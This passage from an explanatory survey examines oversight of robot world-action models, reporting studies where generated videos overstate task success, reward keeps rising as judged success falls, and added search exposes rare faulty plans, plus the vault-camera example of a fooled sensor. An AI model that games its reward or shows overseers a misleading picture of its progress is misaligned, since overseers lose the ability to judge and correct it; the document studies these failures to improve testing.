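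*Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a larger mismatch in a world-action model. At each of four points in training, the model generated videos and actions for 100 runs, and a separate world model predicted what the actions would lead to. A classifier then judged whether the last image of each generated video and each predicted result showed a finished task. The share of generated videos that did rose from 18% to 50% during training, while the share of predicted results stayed between 6% and 13%. An overseer who watched only the generated videos would have thought the robot was improving much faster than it was.

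Both figures come from predictions, but the real robot also failed often, with a success rate of 43.4%. Qiao and colleagues raised that rate to 75.1% by training the part of the network that outputs actions, with a higher reward when the two predictions agreed and the task ended in the desired state.

In a test of this training on one task, the reward kept rising after the classifier's estimate of success began to fall. The grader-optimisation argument predicts this pattern, and here it appeared in policy training. Qiao and colleagues suggest the milder explanation that the new behaviour no longer resembled what the world model had learned, so the model's predictions became less reliable.

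#### Does the predicted future drive the action?

Explicit search ranks plans by their predicted futures, but a world-action model might generate a future and largely ignore it.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, tested this by altering the generated future while the network was producing its actions. Mixing up to 50% noise into the future changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order of the two future segments reduced success by 6–11% on familiar tasks and by 24–32% under unfamiliar conditions, such as a moved camera.

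The generated future therefore influences the action, but mostly through the order of events. An overseer who checks exactly where a cup ends up may be checking a detail that hardly affects the action. The evidence for this is limited because a future mixed with 50% noise may still show roughly where the cup is.

Some newer systems act without generating a predicted future. *iWAM* (2026) runs its video model once and passes the internal activations to the part that chooses actions. This saves time but leaves the overseer no video to inspect.

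#### Checking the prediction

When a system makes a prediction, an overseer can test it. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether predicted changes matched the actions meant to cause them. Across many tasks, they matched better in successful runs than in failed ones. WISE (Ahmed and colleagues) includes a similar check. When candidates were selected using only that check, success rose from 6% to 16%, or from three to eight successes in 50 trials.

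*When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a system that compares predicted images with real ones as the robot moves, and makes a new plan when the old one no longer seems reliable. This check works only after the robot has started to act, so it is most useful for mistakes the robot can undo.

Neither kind of check helps if the camera doesn't capture the problem. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If it predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond might be safe, or a thief might have taken it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera.

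### Adding search after the tests

Suppose a laboratory tests a network as a policy, and one in 1,000 of its plans is the faulty plan from the quantilizer example. A tester who watches 200 decisions has an 82% chance of never seeing that plan. If someone later adds a search that picks the best of 50 plans by the faulty score, the system will choose the faulty plan about ten times in 200 decisions, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

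Search can also make a network much more capable than the tests suggested, as Zhang and Li's results on Push-T show. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes to split a failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = model error + search error

Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, score and computing budget. Search error is the rest of a planner's failure rate. If the standard planner fails 40% of the time and another fails 25% under the same conditions, at least 15 of those 40 percentage points are search error. A success rate therefore depends on the weights, score, search and budget together.

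Adding search can be easy if the network already predicts futures. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) added a planner to two world-action models. The planner needs future observations, which the models do not normally return, so the paper's software adapts their interfaces to return these along with the actions.

Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this kind of conversion. Crosby and colleagues added their corrective planner without access to the policy's weights, though training its separate world model and value function took far more than a few lines of code. With the planner, a real robot's success rate at opening a lunchbox rose from 40% to 60%.

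The effect of adding search can be hard to predict. When Crosby and colleagues added their planner to a retrained version of a policy, success at opening a drawer rose from 81.0% to 95.3%, but success on a task that also required putting a bowl in the drawer fell from 75.3% to 66.0%. Sometimes search changes very little, as with the selectors that barely beat random choice on Cosmos Policy.

Training a policy to copy a planner, as Habi does, also matters for oversight, because the policy can inherit the planner's mistakes but doesn't produce a predicted future for anyone to check.

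Testers should therefore record the score, the type of search and the number of candidates, and test again if any of them changes. They can't try every search that someone might add to released weights, but they can include at least one strong one.
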